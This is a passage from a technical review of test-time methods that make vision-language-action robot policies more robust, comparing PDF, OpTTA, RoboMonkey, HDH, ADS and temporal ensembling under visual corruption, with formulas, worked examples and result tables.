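In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to correct what they call trajectory overfitting, in which a policy repeats a movement from its training whatever the camera shows. In one example, the gripper fails to pick up a bowl but still travels to the plate. The arm moves in much the same way when the bowl is masked out of the image. The researchers found that slightly altering the image could stop the repetition and make the policy attend to the bowl again.

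PDF works with policies such as OpenVLA, which choose each part of an action from a fixed set of K values. At every step, it first measures how undecided the policy is:

uncertainty = entropy of the prediction / log K

The result is 0 if the policy puts all its probability on one value and 1 if every value is equally likely. A scheduler then decides how many altered copies of the image to make:

number of copies = 3 × uncertainty

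The policy processes each copy as well as the original, and the value with the most votes wins.

With a maximum of three copies, the scheduler makes very few. Suppose K is 256 and the policy is evenly split between two values. Its uncertainty is log 2 / log 256, or one eighth, so the formula gives 0.375 copies. Rounding down would give no copies, and rounding up would give one, which could tie the vote at one each. The formula reaches one full copy only when the policy is about as uncertain as an even split among six values.

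PDF normally votes on each part of the action separately. If three images lead to "left, down, open", "left, level, close" and "right, down, close", the result is "left, down, close", which none of them produced. Zang and colleagues prefer this to voting on whole actions because the copies rarely produce the same whole action, and the robot then falls back on its original choice. In their comparison on four LIBERO tasks, neither method did better on every task: separate votes succeeded in 68%, 86%, 96% and 58% of attempts, and whole-action votes in 88%, 64%, 90% and 58%.

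### What PDF learns when an attempt ends

The policy's own weights stay fixed. PDF adds a small network, the perturbation head, which receives the policy's internal features and adds a correction to the score of each possible value. It does not change during an attempt. When the attempt ends, the environment reports success, failure or a total score, and PDF updates the head with this loss:

loss = −(r − b) × log(probability of the chosen actions) + λ × (distance from the original policy, after good results only)

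Here r is the result, b is a baseline, and λ sets the strength of the second term. With r = 1 for success, r = 0 for failure and b = 0.7, a success raises the probability of the chosen actions with a weight of 0.3, and a failure lowers it with a weight of 0.7. The second term keeps the head from moving far from the original policy after a success.

The result of an attempt does not identify which action was at fault. If the robot makes 300 good movements and then drops the bowl, the loss discourages the good movements along with the one that dropped it. Averaging this out takes many attempts. Zang and colleagues write that policies train for 50 episodes before evaluation, which probably means the head learns from 50 attempts before the scored ones begin.

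They wait for a real result because a policy can be confidently wrong. In that case, a method such as Tent strengthens the mistake, and the confidence-based rewards of Chen and colleagues carry some of the same risk.

### PDF's results on clean images

The main tests used OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, with 50 scored attempts per task. The table gives success rates (%) from the test in which Zang and colleagues removed parts of PDF.

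| Suite | OpenVLA | Voting only | Feedback only | Full PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85 | 80 | 86 | 89 |
| Object | 62 | 50 | 67 | 72 |
| Goal | 81 | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| Long | 56 | 56 | 57 | 59 |

PDF raised average success by about 5 points. Success rose on all four suites, but only the gain on LIBERO-Object is clearly larger than chance could produce within one suite.

Voting alone lowered the average by about 5 points, and feedback alone raised it by 1 to 2, so the benefit comes almost entirely from combining them. Perhaps the head learns to correct errors that the altered copies introduce, but the experiment does not show this. A test of different copy budgets makes the role of voting harder to understand, because success generally fell as the maximum rose from zero to four copies. Zang and colleagues still chose three as the best compromise.

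The headline gain of 7.4 points comes from another table in the same paper, where OpenVLA scores 76% on LIBERO-Goal, not 81%. This 5-point difference in the baseline is as large as PDF's gain in some suites. The choice of baseline matters even more on LIBERO-Object, where PDF's 72% is 14 points below the published OpenVLA score of 86%. Zang and colleagues' own run of OpenVLA scored far lower than the published figure. Averaged over the four suites, PDF is less than 2 points ahead of the published OpenVLA.

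PDF also raised the average score of Jat, a policy that plays 57 Atari games, from 0.97 to 1.07, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. Scores rose in 47 of the games, but five of them accounted for more than two fifths of the total gain.

None of these tests used corrupted images. Zang and colleagues target small shifts, such as a changed object pose, and test them only through the ordinary variation in LIBERO's starting positions. They cite LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, as evidence that policies are fragile, but did not run PDF on it. A recovered share therefore cannot be calculated.

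PDF may not help much with severe corruption. The votes all come from one damaged image, so they may agree on the wrong action. PDF also needs successful attempts to learn from, and π0.5 succeeded only 2% of the time with half its image lines missing, or about once in fifty attempts. PDF looks more promising for mild damage that lasts for days, such as a scratched lens, because its corrections persist from one attempt to the next.

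All the experiments ran on one V100 data-centre GPU, and the head has 9 million trainable parameters. The paper claims real-time efficiency but gives no delay in seconds. The policy has to process the original image first, because its uncertainty on that image sets the number of copies. Even if it then processes the copies together, each step that uses them takes twice the normal time, or about a third of a second at the speed OpenVLA reached in the BYOVLA tests.

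### A planner that learns from its predictions

OpTTA adapts a world model, the kind of network that ForkCast uses to predict the results of candidate actions. In OpTTA, a planner uses the world model's predictions to choose every movement. The world model and planner replace the policy, so OpTTA cannot simply be added to a frozen VLA.

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, give the system a picture of the goal. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into lists of numbers, and a predictor estimates how the first list would change after a given movement. The planner scores a sequence of movements by its predicted distance from the goal:

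cost = Σ w_k × ‖predicted state after step k − goal state‖²

where w_k is the weight of step k. The planner samples 200 sequences, keeps the best 30, samples new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot then executes the first of the five planned steps and plans again, up to 30 times.

The simplest way to adapt a world-model planner is to correct its predictions. After each step, *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compares the state the model predicted with the state the encoder computes from the new image. It then takes one gradient step on a few layers to reduce this difference over the five most recent steps. The error signal needs no labels and is available during the attempt, and the model returns to its original weights before the next task.

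### Why better predictions need not give better plans

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that world models are trained to predict the next state, but a planner uses them to search for a whole sequence of actions.

Adapting during the task adds another problem, because the model gets feedback only on the actions the planner chose. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between pushing a block from the left and from the right. The model predicts that the left push will leave the block 4 cm from its goal and the right push 6 cm, but the right push would actually leave it 1 cm away. The planner chooses the left push, and the block stops 4 cm from the goal, as predicted. Since there is no prediction error to correct, the planner never tries the better push.

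OpTTA adds a second term to the loss:

loss = prediction error on recent steps + α × average cost of the 200 candidate plans

The second term makes the model "optimistic," meaning that its candidate plans appear to end closer to the goal. In the example, it lowers the predicted distance for both pushes. Observations keep the estimate for the left push near 4 cm, but none constrain the estimate for the right push, so it can fall below 4 cm and the planner will try that push. If the right push turns out to be bad, the robot has wasted a step, and the prediction term corrects the model.

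The idea dates from Kumar and Becker's 1982 work on adaptive control. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies rewards. OpTTA has no rewards, so it uses the distance to the goal image instead.

The weight α keeps either term from dominating:

α = √(k / 30) × (size of the prediction gradient / size of the planning gradient)

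where k is the number of the current replan. Optimism therefore starts at zero, reaches about half the strength of the prediction term at k = 8, and keeps growing. The planning term changes only the predictor. If it could also change the encoder, the system might learn to make every image look like the goal.

Mete and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model can plan more successfully without predicting more accurately. OpTTA solved more tasks than AdaJEPA, but its prediction error on the steps it executed was not consistently lower. On Reacher, where the agent has to reach a target, OpTTA's model was more accurate about a successful route that the agent had never taken. On PushT, where the agent pushes a block into place, the two models were about equally accurate on such a route. At one darkening level, reversing the second term, which made the model slightly pessimistic, lowered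 success from 44.7% with prediction alone to 32.7% on PushT, and from 70.7% to 60.7% on Reacher. OpTTA reached 76.0% on PushT and 75.3% on Reacher in the same conditions.

### Results under visual corruption

Mete and colleagues tested seven corruptions: blur, salt-and-pepper noise, darkening, image shifts, and changes in gamma (a non-linear brightness adjustment), hue and contrast. The table gives success (%) after 30 replans, averaged over all seven. The world models are LeWM, TS (temporal straightening) and DINO-WM, whose encoder is always frozen.

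| Task and world model | Frozen | AdaJEPA, predictor | OpTTA, predictor | AdaJEPA, predictor and encoder | OpTTA, predictor and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, LeWM | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 68.4 |
| PushT, TS | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 60.7 | 74.7 |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 | – | – |
| Reacher, LeWM | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 |

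For LeWM and TS, each corruption score is an average over four severity levels, with 250 episodes per level. DINO-WM was tested at only one level per corruption. Mete and colleagues chose the levels separately for each model and task. With LeWM, blur ranged from 2 to 8 on PushT and Reacher but only from 0.5 to 2 on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Because the levels differ, the scores can't be used to rank the tasks by robustness.

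Adapting the encoder as well as the predictor made almost no difference to OpTTA, but it added between 1 and 2.5 points to AdaJEPA's gains on PushT and Reacher. Wang and colleagues had found a clearer disadvantage in updating only the predictor under visual changes. They reasoned that the error enters through the encoder and the predictor can't fully correct it. Optimism may compensate for some of that error.

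The effect varies by corruption. This table gives LeWM's success (%) with frozen weights and then with OpTTA adapting only the predictor, averaged over the four levels.

| Corruption | PushT | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 77.6 → 85.5 | 52.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 62.5 |
| Darkening | 54.8 → 61.8 | 61.2 → 82.5 | 55.2 → 49.9 |
| Gamma | 76.7 → 87.8 | 22.5 → 54.5 | 79.2 → 77.7 |
| Hue | 44.1 → 52.4 | 56.5 → 72.8 | 64.6 → 62.3 |
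| Contrast | 43.5 → 58.3 | 69.0 → 85.0 | 57.4 → 53.2 |
| Image shift | 59.5 → 73.4 | 23.2 → 42.7 | 40.6 → 38.3 |

Under salt-and-pepper noise, OpTTA gained 7.0 points on PushT and 4.3 on Reacher.

On PushT, the adaptation seems to improve a mediocre model whether or not the image is damaged, so these gains are mostly not recovery from corruption. OpTTA raised LeWM's success by 12.0 points on clean images and 10.0 on corrupted ones, so the gap did not shrink. With TS, LeWM gained 23.2 points on clean images and 26.1 on corrupted ones. Reacher gives better evidence of recovery, because LeWM solved 98.4% of clean episodes there and OpTTA recovered about 40% of the success lost to corruption.

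Adaptation cannot recover a distinction the encoder has lost. When Mete and colleagues recoloured the PushT block red, OpTTA raised success only from 16.0% to 18.0%. Wang and colleagues saw modest gains in similar tests and suspect that the model uses colour to tell the movable block from the fixed marker.

The clearest harm was in TwoRoom, where both methods lowered average success under corruption, whichever layers they adapted. The worst result was under blur when they also adapted the encoder, with AdaJEPA lowering success by 9.3 points and OpTTA by 8.5. The one clear exception was on shifted images, where OpTTA raised success by 3.8 points when it also adapted the encoder. Optimism can't be the main cause of the harm, since AdaJEPA doesn't use it and also lowered success. Mete and colleagues leave the cause open. A user might not have noticed the problem in a trial on clean images, where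 the losses were only 0.4 to 2.4 points.

Adaptation adds a small delay for two of the three models. On a workstation GPU, a replan with LeWM took 118 ms without adaptation, 141 ms with AdaJEPA and 163 ms with OpTTA. With TS, the times were 379, 389 and 410 ms. DINO-WM took 2.96 seconds without adaptation and 5.23 seconds with OpTTA, or 3.30 seconds if OpTTA used only the best 30 plans.

### Which feedback is more useful

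PDF's feedback measures what the user cares about, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and does not depend on the policy's reading of a blurred image. But a person or another system has to report the result, and the report comes too late to help the current attempt. If a drop lands on the lens halfway through a task, PDF can only keep voting until the attempt ends. Fifty attempts also give only fifty yes-or-no results, each covering hundreds of actions.

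The world model gets a new signal of hundreds of numbers after every executed step, which covers five simulator steps in these tests, so the signal can correct the model while the attempt is still under way. However, the encoder computes the target state from the same damaged camera image, and no independent source checks it. If dirt hides the block in every frame, the model can learn to predict the dirty view accurately without learning where the block is. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* has the same weakness, because its target is also the next camera image. OpTTA's optimistic term adds a preference for models in which the goal looks reachable, but no new measurement.

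A robot could use both signals, correcting its predictions during an attempt and then using the final result to decide whether to keep the corrections for the next one. On TwoRoom, where adaptation did harm, comparing a few dozen attempts with and without it might reveal the problem, if the robot could reliably tell success from failure.

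## Sampling many actions and scoring them with a trained verifier: RoboMonkey

PDF chooses an action by voting among a few versions of the policy's own prediction. RoboMonkey leaves the image and the policy unchanged and uses a second model, trained to distinguish better actions from worse ones, to make the choice.

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) tested how much choosing well among candidate actions could reduce a policy's error. For each of 1,000 moments from BridgeData V2, they generated up to 10,000 candidates and measured how close the best one came to the human demonstrator's action. With OpenVLA and 10,000 candidates, picking the best one cut the error by 59.3%. Even when the candidates were completely random, the best of more than 100 beat OpenVLA's usual prediction. But this selection used the demonstrator's action, which a working robot does not have, so RoboMonkey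 trains a verifier to choose instead.

### Training the verifier

For each recorded moment, the policy samples several actions, and clustering reduces them to a small, varied set. In every pair from that set, RoboMonkey labels the action closer to the demonstrator's as the better one, so nobody has to rate actions by hand. Kwok and colleagues built 20 million such comparisons.

The verifier is LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whose output layer they replaced with one that returns a single score. It receives the current camera image, the instruction and one candidate action. Its training loss for a pair is

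loss = −log σ(R_W − R_L − 0.1 × (Δ* − Δ)²)

R_W and R_L are the scores of the winning and losing actions, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Δ* is the difference between the two actions' errors, and Δ is the size of the difference between their scores. Suppose the winner's error is 0.1, the loser's is 0.3, and the verifier scores them 1.2 and 0.7. The squared term is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.48. If the verifier swapped the two scores, the loss would be 0.98.

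Kwok and colleagues also trained a verifier to predict each action's error directly instead of learning from pairs. The two verifiers did about equally well on familiar data, but with new instructions and environments, the actions chosen by the pairwise verifier from 64 candidates had 6% less error.

The labels penalize any departure from the demonstration, even a safe one. If the demonstrator passed a cup on the left, a movement that would pass it safely on the right has a large error and may rank below one that heads straight into the cup.

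### One decision, step by step

On the physical robot, RoboMonkey samples five actions from OpenVLA. It fits a Gaussian distribution to their position and rotation values and sets the gripper state by majority vote. It then draws 16 new candidates from the Gaussian, and the robot executes the one with the highest verifier score.

In this invented example, the five samples move the gripper sideways by 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 mm and down by 8, 12, 10, 9 and 11 mm. Four keep the gripper open and one closes it. The averages are 6 mm sideways and 10 mm down, each with a standard deviation of about 1.4 mm, and the gripper stays open. Four of the new candidates might look like this:

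| Candidate | Sideways | Down | Gripper | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 mm | 11.2 mm | open | 1.3 |
| B | 6.4 mm | 9.8 mm | open | 0.8 |
| C | 7.9 mm | 10.5 mm | open | −0.4 |
| D | 3.8 mm | 8.7 mm | open | 0.2 |

The robot executes A, a movement that none of the five samples contained.

The policy limits what the verifier can choose. Every candidate has the same gripper state, so if three of the five samples close the gripper too early, the verifier can't prevent it. If the correct sideways movement is 12 mm, it lies more than four standard deviations from the average, and 16 draws will almost never include it. A Gaussian also has a single peak, so if three samples steer 10 mm left of an obstacle and two steer 10 mm right, the average is 2 mm left, and many candidates will point at the obstacle.

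### Results and trial counts

| Test | Attempts per method | OpenVLA | With RoboMonkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four tasks | three random seeds | about 38% | 47.5% |
| Physical WidowX arm, four tasks | 40 | 35% | 60% |
| LIBERO-10, verifier fine-tuned on LIBERO | 500 | 49.8% | 56.5% |

The reported SimplerEnv gain is probably too high. Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of samples and candidates and reported the best result for each task, which favours lucky runs. In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran RoboMonkey on the same four tasks, always with eight candidates. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 37.0% to 40.5%, a gain of 7 successes in 200 attempts that could be due to chance. On the carrot task, the success rate fell from 22% to 12%.

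On LIBERO-10, three of the ten tasks accounted for 70% of the gain. The success rate for putting soup and sauce in a basket rose from 36% to 59%, while five other tasks changed by 2 percentage points or less.

The robot trials covered an instruction and a hammer shape that were both absent from the training data, a pepper among distractors, and a yellow banana that had to go into a yellow basket. RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts and OpenVLA in 14. A gap this large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. V-GPS, an earlier verifier trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data, succeeded in 12. OpenVLA failed all ten attempts with the banana, and Kwok and colleagues think it could not tell the banana from the basket.

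### What more candidates add

With a perfect selector, the error falls roughly as a power of the number of candidates. If one power law held from 1 to 10,000 candidates, a 59.3% reduction at 10,000 would mean that each doubling cut the error by about 6.5%, and 64 candidates would cut it by about a third. RoboMonkey's verifier cut the error by 21% with 64 candidates, roughly two thirds of the reduction estimated for a perfect selector.

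A weak verifier can do worse with more candidates, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad action that it mistakenly scores highly. V-GPS reduced OpenVLA's error by at most about 6%, and its results got worse beyond eight candidates. RoboMonkey showed no such decline up to 64 candidates.

These are errors in single predicted actions, and success rates level off with fewer candidates. Zhao, Guo and colleagues' own verifier raised OpenVLA's success rate on SimplerEnv from 37% with one candidate to 55% with eight, but only to 56% with 32.

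### The control rate

RoboMonkey takes about 650 ms to sample and score 16 candidates on an H100, so the robot makes about 1.5 decisions per second. OpenVLA alone takes 130 to 150 ms, which allows about seven decisions per second. Because OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, a robot using RoboMonkey waits about 650 ms for each small movement.

Kwok and colleagues report that the Gaussian step reduces the total delay by 41.3%. Sampling 16 actions from OpenVLA takes 720 ms even with software that processes them together, while sampling four takes 280 ms. Drawing extra candidates from a Gaussian takes almost no time, so only the verifier's time grows, from 92 ms for one candidate to 350 ms for 16 and 1.3 seconds for 64. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still be too slow for tasks that need fast control.

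### A damaged image reaches the verifier too

Kwok and colleagues did not test RoboMonkey on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images. Their unfamiliar conditions were new instructions, objects, shapes and distractors, with small unavoidable differences in lighting and camera position. In those tests, the policy's errors came from misinterpreting clear images, so a verifier could do better with the same images. Blur and noise remove information from the image, so the 25-point gain on the robot is not an estimate of the gain to expect with damaged images.

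In the worked example, if a damaged image showed the block 6 mm to the side instead of its true 12 mm, all five samples would shift towards 6 mm. The verifier receives the same image, so it would probably also give the highest score to an action near 6 mm.

The policy and the verifier may not fail on the same images, though, because RoboMonkey's verifier has its own image encoder, which could tolerate some kinds of noise better than the policy's. One could test this in simulation by giving the damaged image only to the policy, then only to the verifier, then to both. If selection helped only when the verifier had a clean image, damage to the verifier's input would be what limits the method.

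*Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) later tested RoboMonkey's verifier on LIBERO-Plus, which includes a sensor-noise category. Across all episodes, the policy succeeded in 76.5% without a verifier and 77.6% with RoboMonkey. *TokenPB* (2026), which scores candidates with the policy's own action-token probabilities, reached 76.9%. In the noise category, RoboMonkey reached 77.8%, but without a score for the policy alone in that category, the effect of selection under noise is unknown.

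Hiratsuka and colleagues compared two trained verifiers on 420 altered LIBERO tasks, with ten episodes per task. One scored the action directly, and the other scored a future state that a world model predicted from the action. The verifier that scored the predicted state tended to do better, especially on tasks that vary the object. Both used the same image encoder, so predicting the future does not give the verifier independent information about the scene when the camera image is degraded.

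VeriSpace adds depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the image. Its verifier uses depth to locate objects in three dimensions and reasons in text about whether an action brings the robot closer to its goal before scoring it. On a physical Franka arm, Zhao, Guo and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of two tasks with unfamiliar objects or placements. Success rose from 53% to 71%. Without the depth input, average success over all their robot tasks fell from 72.3% to 63.6%.

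These tests also used clear images. Depth from a separate sensor could in principle help when the colour image is blurred, because it would add new information. But Zhao, Guo and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the depth in their training data from ordinary colour images. Estimating depth this way from a damaged image would introduce errors into the verifier's second input as well.

### Sixteen samples that are almost the same

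Selection can also fail on clear images if the candidates are too similar. Zhao, Ye and colleagues found this problem in a policy that generates actions by flow matching, as SmolVLA and the π0 models do. Fine-tuning teaches such a policy to turn many different draws of random noise into the same demonstrated action, so its output depends less on the noise as it learns. After standard training, samples for the same image differed by only 0.003 on average in normalised units.

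They express the similarity as

effective candidates = M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ)

where M is the number of candidates and ρ is their average correlation. If 16 candidates have a correlation of 0.91, the result is 16 / 14.65, or about 1.09. Zhao, Ye and colleagues' main text equates this with 1.09 independent candidates, but their appendix corrects that reading. The samples are still statistically independent, and the index only measures how alike the resulting movements are.

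They then measured how much selection could help on RoboCasa, a simulated set of household tasks. For each number of candidates, they compared RoboMonkey's choice with a perfect selector, which tried every candidate and succeeded if any worked. The table gives success rates (%).

| Candidates | Standard training, RoboMonkey | Standard training, perfect choice | Modified training, RoboMonkey | Modified training, perfect choice |
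|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 8 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 63.0 |
| 16 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 64.2 |

With standard training, sampling 16 candidate actions and choosing among them with RoboMonkey's verifier raised the policy's success rate by 0.7 points. A perfect choice would have raised it by only 3.1 points, so no verifier could have helped much.

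RoboMonkey's Gaussian step probably wouldn't solve this, because its width comes from the policy's own samples. If those are nearly identical, so are the new candidates. Adding a fixed amount of noise spreads them out, but many of the resulting actions fail. In a test without a verifier, noise set at 20% gave a spread of 0.044 and lowered success on RoboCasa from 54.9% to 39.8%. Stopping training early keeps more variety, but the policy succeeded in only 43.0% of episodes when it was a third of the way through training.

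Zhao, Ye and colleagues' remedy, Action Dynamic Sampling (ADS), changes the policy's training. At each step in the second half of training, the policy generates eight extra actions from fresh noise. ADS scores each one by its flow support:

flow support = log p(z) − ∫ Tr(J) dt

Here p(z) is the probability density of the starting noise z, and J describes how the network's direction of movement changes when the unfinished action changes slightly. A negative trace, Tr(J), means neighbouring paths are converging, so an action on which many paths converge scores higher than an isolated one. ADS adds a loss that moves the policy's main prediction towards better-supported actions while keeping some alternatives available.

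The scoring step is necessary. When all eight extra actions counted equally, the spread grew to 0.029, but success without a verifier fell to 48.6%. With the scores, the spread was 0.021 and success was 56.4%, slightly above standard training.

The last two columns of the table show the results with a verifier. After modified training, a perfect choice among 16 candidates would add 7.8 points to the policy's single-sample success, but RoboMonkey adds only 1.7. It captures less than a quarter of the possible gain with either kind of training. With more varied proposals, the verifier's errors therefore become the larger limit on success.

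ADS also raised RoboMonkey's score in the LIBERO-Plus noise category from 77.8% to 81.6%. Its overall score rose almost as much, from 77.6% to 81.3%, so this isn't evidence that ADS helps especially with noise. Part of the gain may come from the policy itself, which improved by 2.9 points overall without a verifier. ADS is a training method rather than an inference-time remedy, so a user with a finished, frozen policy can't apply it. It adds no delay on the robot but needs 3.4 times the computation of standard training.

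### A small verifier for a frozen π0.5

*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay with HDH (Hindsight Decision Model with History), a verifier of only 845,000 parameters. The policy, a frozen π0.5, samples two action chunks, and the verifier picks one. The robot executes the first eight actions of that chunk before replanning.

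HDH learns from the policy's own attempts instead of demonstrations. In simulation, Hsieh and colleagues let π0.5 attempt each task 100 times, then trained a separate verifier per task on 80 of those attempts. They labelled each executed group of actions with the final result of its attempt, much as in PDF, but finished training before deployment. The verifier also receives a summary of up to three earlier decisions, which helps it recognise which parts of a task the robot has completed.

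| Test | Attempts per method | π0.5 | Random choice of two | HDH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four LIBERO-10 tasks | 600 | 78.8% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Three tasks on a Franka arm | 150 | 44.7% | not run | 67.3% |

The simulated gain of 3.5 points could be chance. The gain on the physical arm is much clearer, with 101 successes against 67. Most of it came from placing a soft toy on a plate, which rose from 32 to 47 successes out of 50, and putting a strawberry in a closet, which rose from 16 to 28. The drawer task improved from 19 to 26, which could also be chance.

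Choosing between two samples from a flow-based policy helped surprisingly much, given that Zhao, Ye and colleagues found such samples to be nearly identical. Hsieh and colleagues' policy may have kept more variety because they fine-tuned it for only 5,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the RoboCasa policy. The type of error may matter too. In some of the toy trials, π0.5 closed the gripper before reaching the object, while HDH continued the approach. Two otherwise similar chunks can differ in when they close the gripper, and RoboMonkey's majority vote would have taken that choice away from the verifier.

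In simulation, HDH raised the median time per decision from 681 to 718 ms, or 5.4%. The percentage understates the slowdown because the 681 ms includes time spent running the simulator. The extra 37 ms would be about a quarter to a half of the 76 to 150 ms that other studies measured for π0.5 alone, but it is still far less than RoboMonkey's verifier needs. Hsieh and colleagues also used two general-purpose vision-language models as verifiers. GPT-5 took 27.7 seconds per decision and GPT-6 Astra took 7.4 seconds, and neither achieved higher average success than HDH.

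HDH depends even more directly on the policy's view of the scene than RoboMonkey does, because it uses image features from the policy's own encoder. Damage that distorts those features will affect both the proposals and their scores. Hsieh and colleagues used only undamaged images, so they did not test this.

An operator could use RoboMonkey's training method to prepare for a lasting fault, such as a scratched lens, by letting the policy attempt the task with the fault present and training the verifier on the results. This would not require new demonstrations or a model of the damage. Like PDF, it would work only if the policy still succeeded sometimes.

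## Choosing or averaging actions without a trained verifier

RoboMonkey and HDH both need a second model trained to judge actions. Other methods use only the policy's own predictions, either averaging them or choosing among them by a fixed rule. These methods need little or no extra training, but they have no separate source of information about the scene when the camera input is degraded.

### Averaging predictions for the same moment

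Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced temporal ensembling as part of ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy for a two-armed robot. ACT predicts a new chunk at every time step, so several chunks contain an action for the same moment. The robot executes their weighted average:

action = Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(−m × i)

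The oldest prediction for that moment, a_0, has the largest weight. With m = 0.5, three predictions have weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A smaller m makes the weights more equal, so new images influence the movement sooner.

Averaging actions makes the arm move more smoothly, and it raised ACT's success by 3.3% over two simulated tasks, each learned from scripted and from human demonstrations. It raised a simpler network's success by 4% but harmed VINN, a method that copies actions from recorded demonstrations. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out a network's modelling errors, which copied actions don't have.

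ACT needs about 10 ms per prediction, so it can run at every step of a robot controlled at 50 Hz. π0.5 takes 76 to 150 ms, which is too slow for that. But any policy that replans before its action chunk runs out already has overlapping predictions, and averaging them adds almost no computation. In the simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, six or seven SmolVLA chunks cover each step, while only two of GR00T's shorter chunks do.

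### Errors that all predictions share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between predictions. Suppose the damaged image shifts every prediction by the same bias b, and each prediction also has its own random error e_i, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of N predictions is then wrong by

b + (e_1 + … + e_N) / N

Squaring this and taking the expected value gives three terms. The first is b². The second, twice b times the average random error, is zero because the random errors have mean zero. The third is the variance of an average of N independent errors, which is σ²/N. The result is

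mean squared error = b² + σ²/N

With a bias of b = 2 and a standard deviation of σ = 1, one prediction has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging 16 predictions lowers it only to about 4.06, and no number of predictions can lower it below 4. On a clean image with b = 0, averaging 16 predictions cuts the error from 1 to about 0.06, so a method that works very well on clean images can help little on damaged ones.

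Switching from a mean to a weighted mean or a median does not remove a shift that all the predictions share. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) points out that this limit applies to every equivariant rule, meaning any rule for which adding b to every input adds b to the output. *ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that blending overlapping chunks only reweights predictions that disagree and leaves the underlying errors in place, so it trains the policy to produce chunks that fit together.

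Which errors the predictions share depends on which frames they come from. If a policy samples 16 chunks from one noisy frame, they all contain the error caused by that frame's noise. The same is true of PDF's votes. Temporal ensembling combines predictions from different frames, so it can average out noise that changes from frame to frame.

Suppose each frame adds an independent random error with variance 4, on top of the policy's variance of 1. Averaging 16 samples from one frame gives an error variance of 4.06, while averaging one sample from each of 16 frames gives 5/16, or 0.31. This assumes that old predictions are as good as new ones, which becomes less true as the scene changes. Blur from a dirty lens is the same in every frame, so temporal ensembling would not remove the error it causes either.

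### How long an undamaged plan helps

When damage begins partway through a task, some of the overlapping predictions still come from clean images. These are useful because, in Lee and colleagues' measurements, the unexecuted part of the last plan made from a clean image was about half as far from the correct plan as a new prediction from the damaged image.

Suppose three predictions cover each moment, and every prediction from a damaged image places the gripper 2 cm too far left. With the weights above, the average is off by only 0.4 cm after the first replan from a damaged image, because the two older predictions are clean and have larger weights. The error grows to 1 cm after the second such replan and 2 cm after the third. Averaging delays the full error, and the delay may be long enough to finish a grasp.

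The median of three predictions is still correct when one is damaged, but it is off by the full 2 cm when two are. If seven predictions cover a step, the median can still be correct with three damaged. SmolVLA replanned every 0.4 seconds in Lee and colleagues' simulation, so three damaged replans would cover about 1.2 seconds.

Jiang tested the median mainly against deliberate attacks on the camera image. Across 25 combinations of set-up and damage level, it was never worse than the weighted mean and was significantly better in 15. The mean is vulnerable because one sufficiently wrong prediction can move it by any amount. The median also recovered performance when some camera frames arrived blank without an attack. It handles occasional blank frames well because most of the overlapping predictions still come from good images.

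Averaging of any kind can help only until the last clean chunk runs out. After the first damaged replan, that takes 42 steps (2.1 seconds) for SmolVLA and 8 steps (0.4 seconds) for GR00T. The later steps also follow an increasingly old plan, which, as with SALT, is wrong if someone has moved the block.

### Choosing a chunk that agrees with earlier plans

Averaging has another weakness that has nothing to do with damaged images. If one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average may hit it. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Decoding*, avoid this by choosing one complete chunk. Their method samples 16 candidates at each replan and compares them with the chunk it chose last time:

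backward loss = Σ_j ρ^j × ‖new action − old action, for the same future step j‖

The factor ρ is below 1, so disagreement at later steps counts less. With ρ = 0.5, a candidate that differs from the old plan by 1 cm at each of three steps has a loss of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

This loss alone would keep the robot on an outdated plan, so a second term compares the candidate with samples from two policies. The strong policy is the finished one, and the weak policy is an early checkpoint of the same model, saved before training was complete:

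forward loss = (1/N) × (total distance to the strong samples − total distance to the weak samples)

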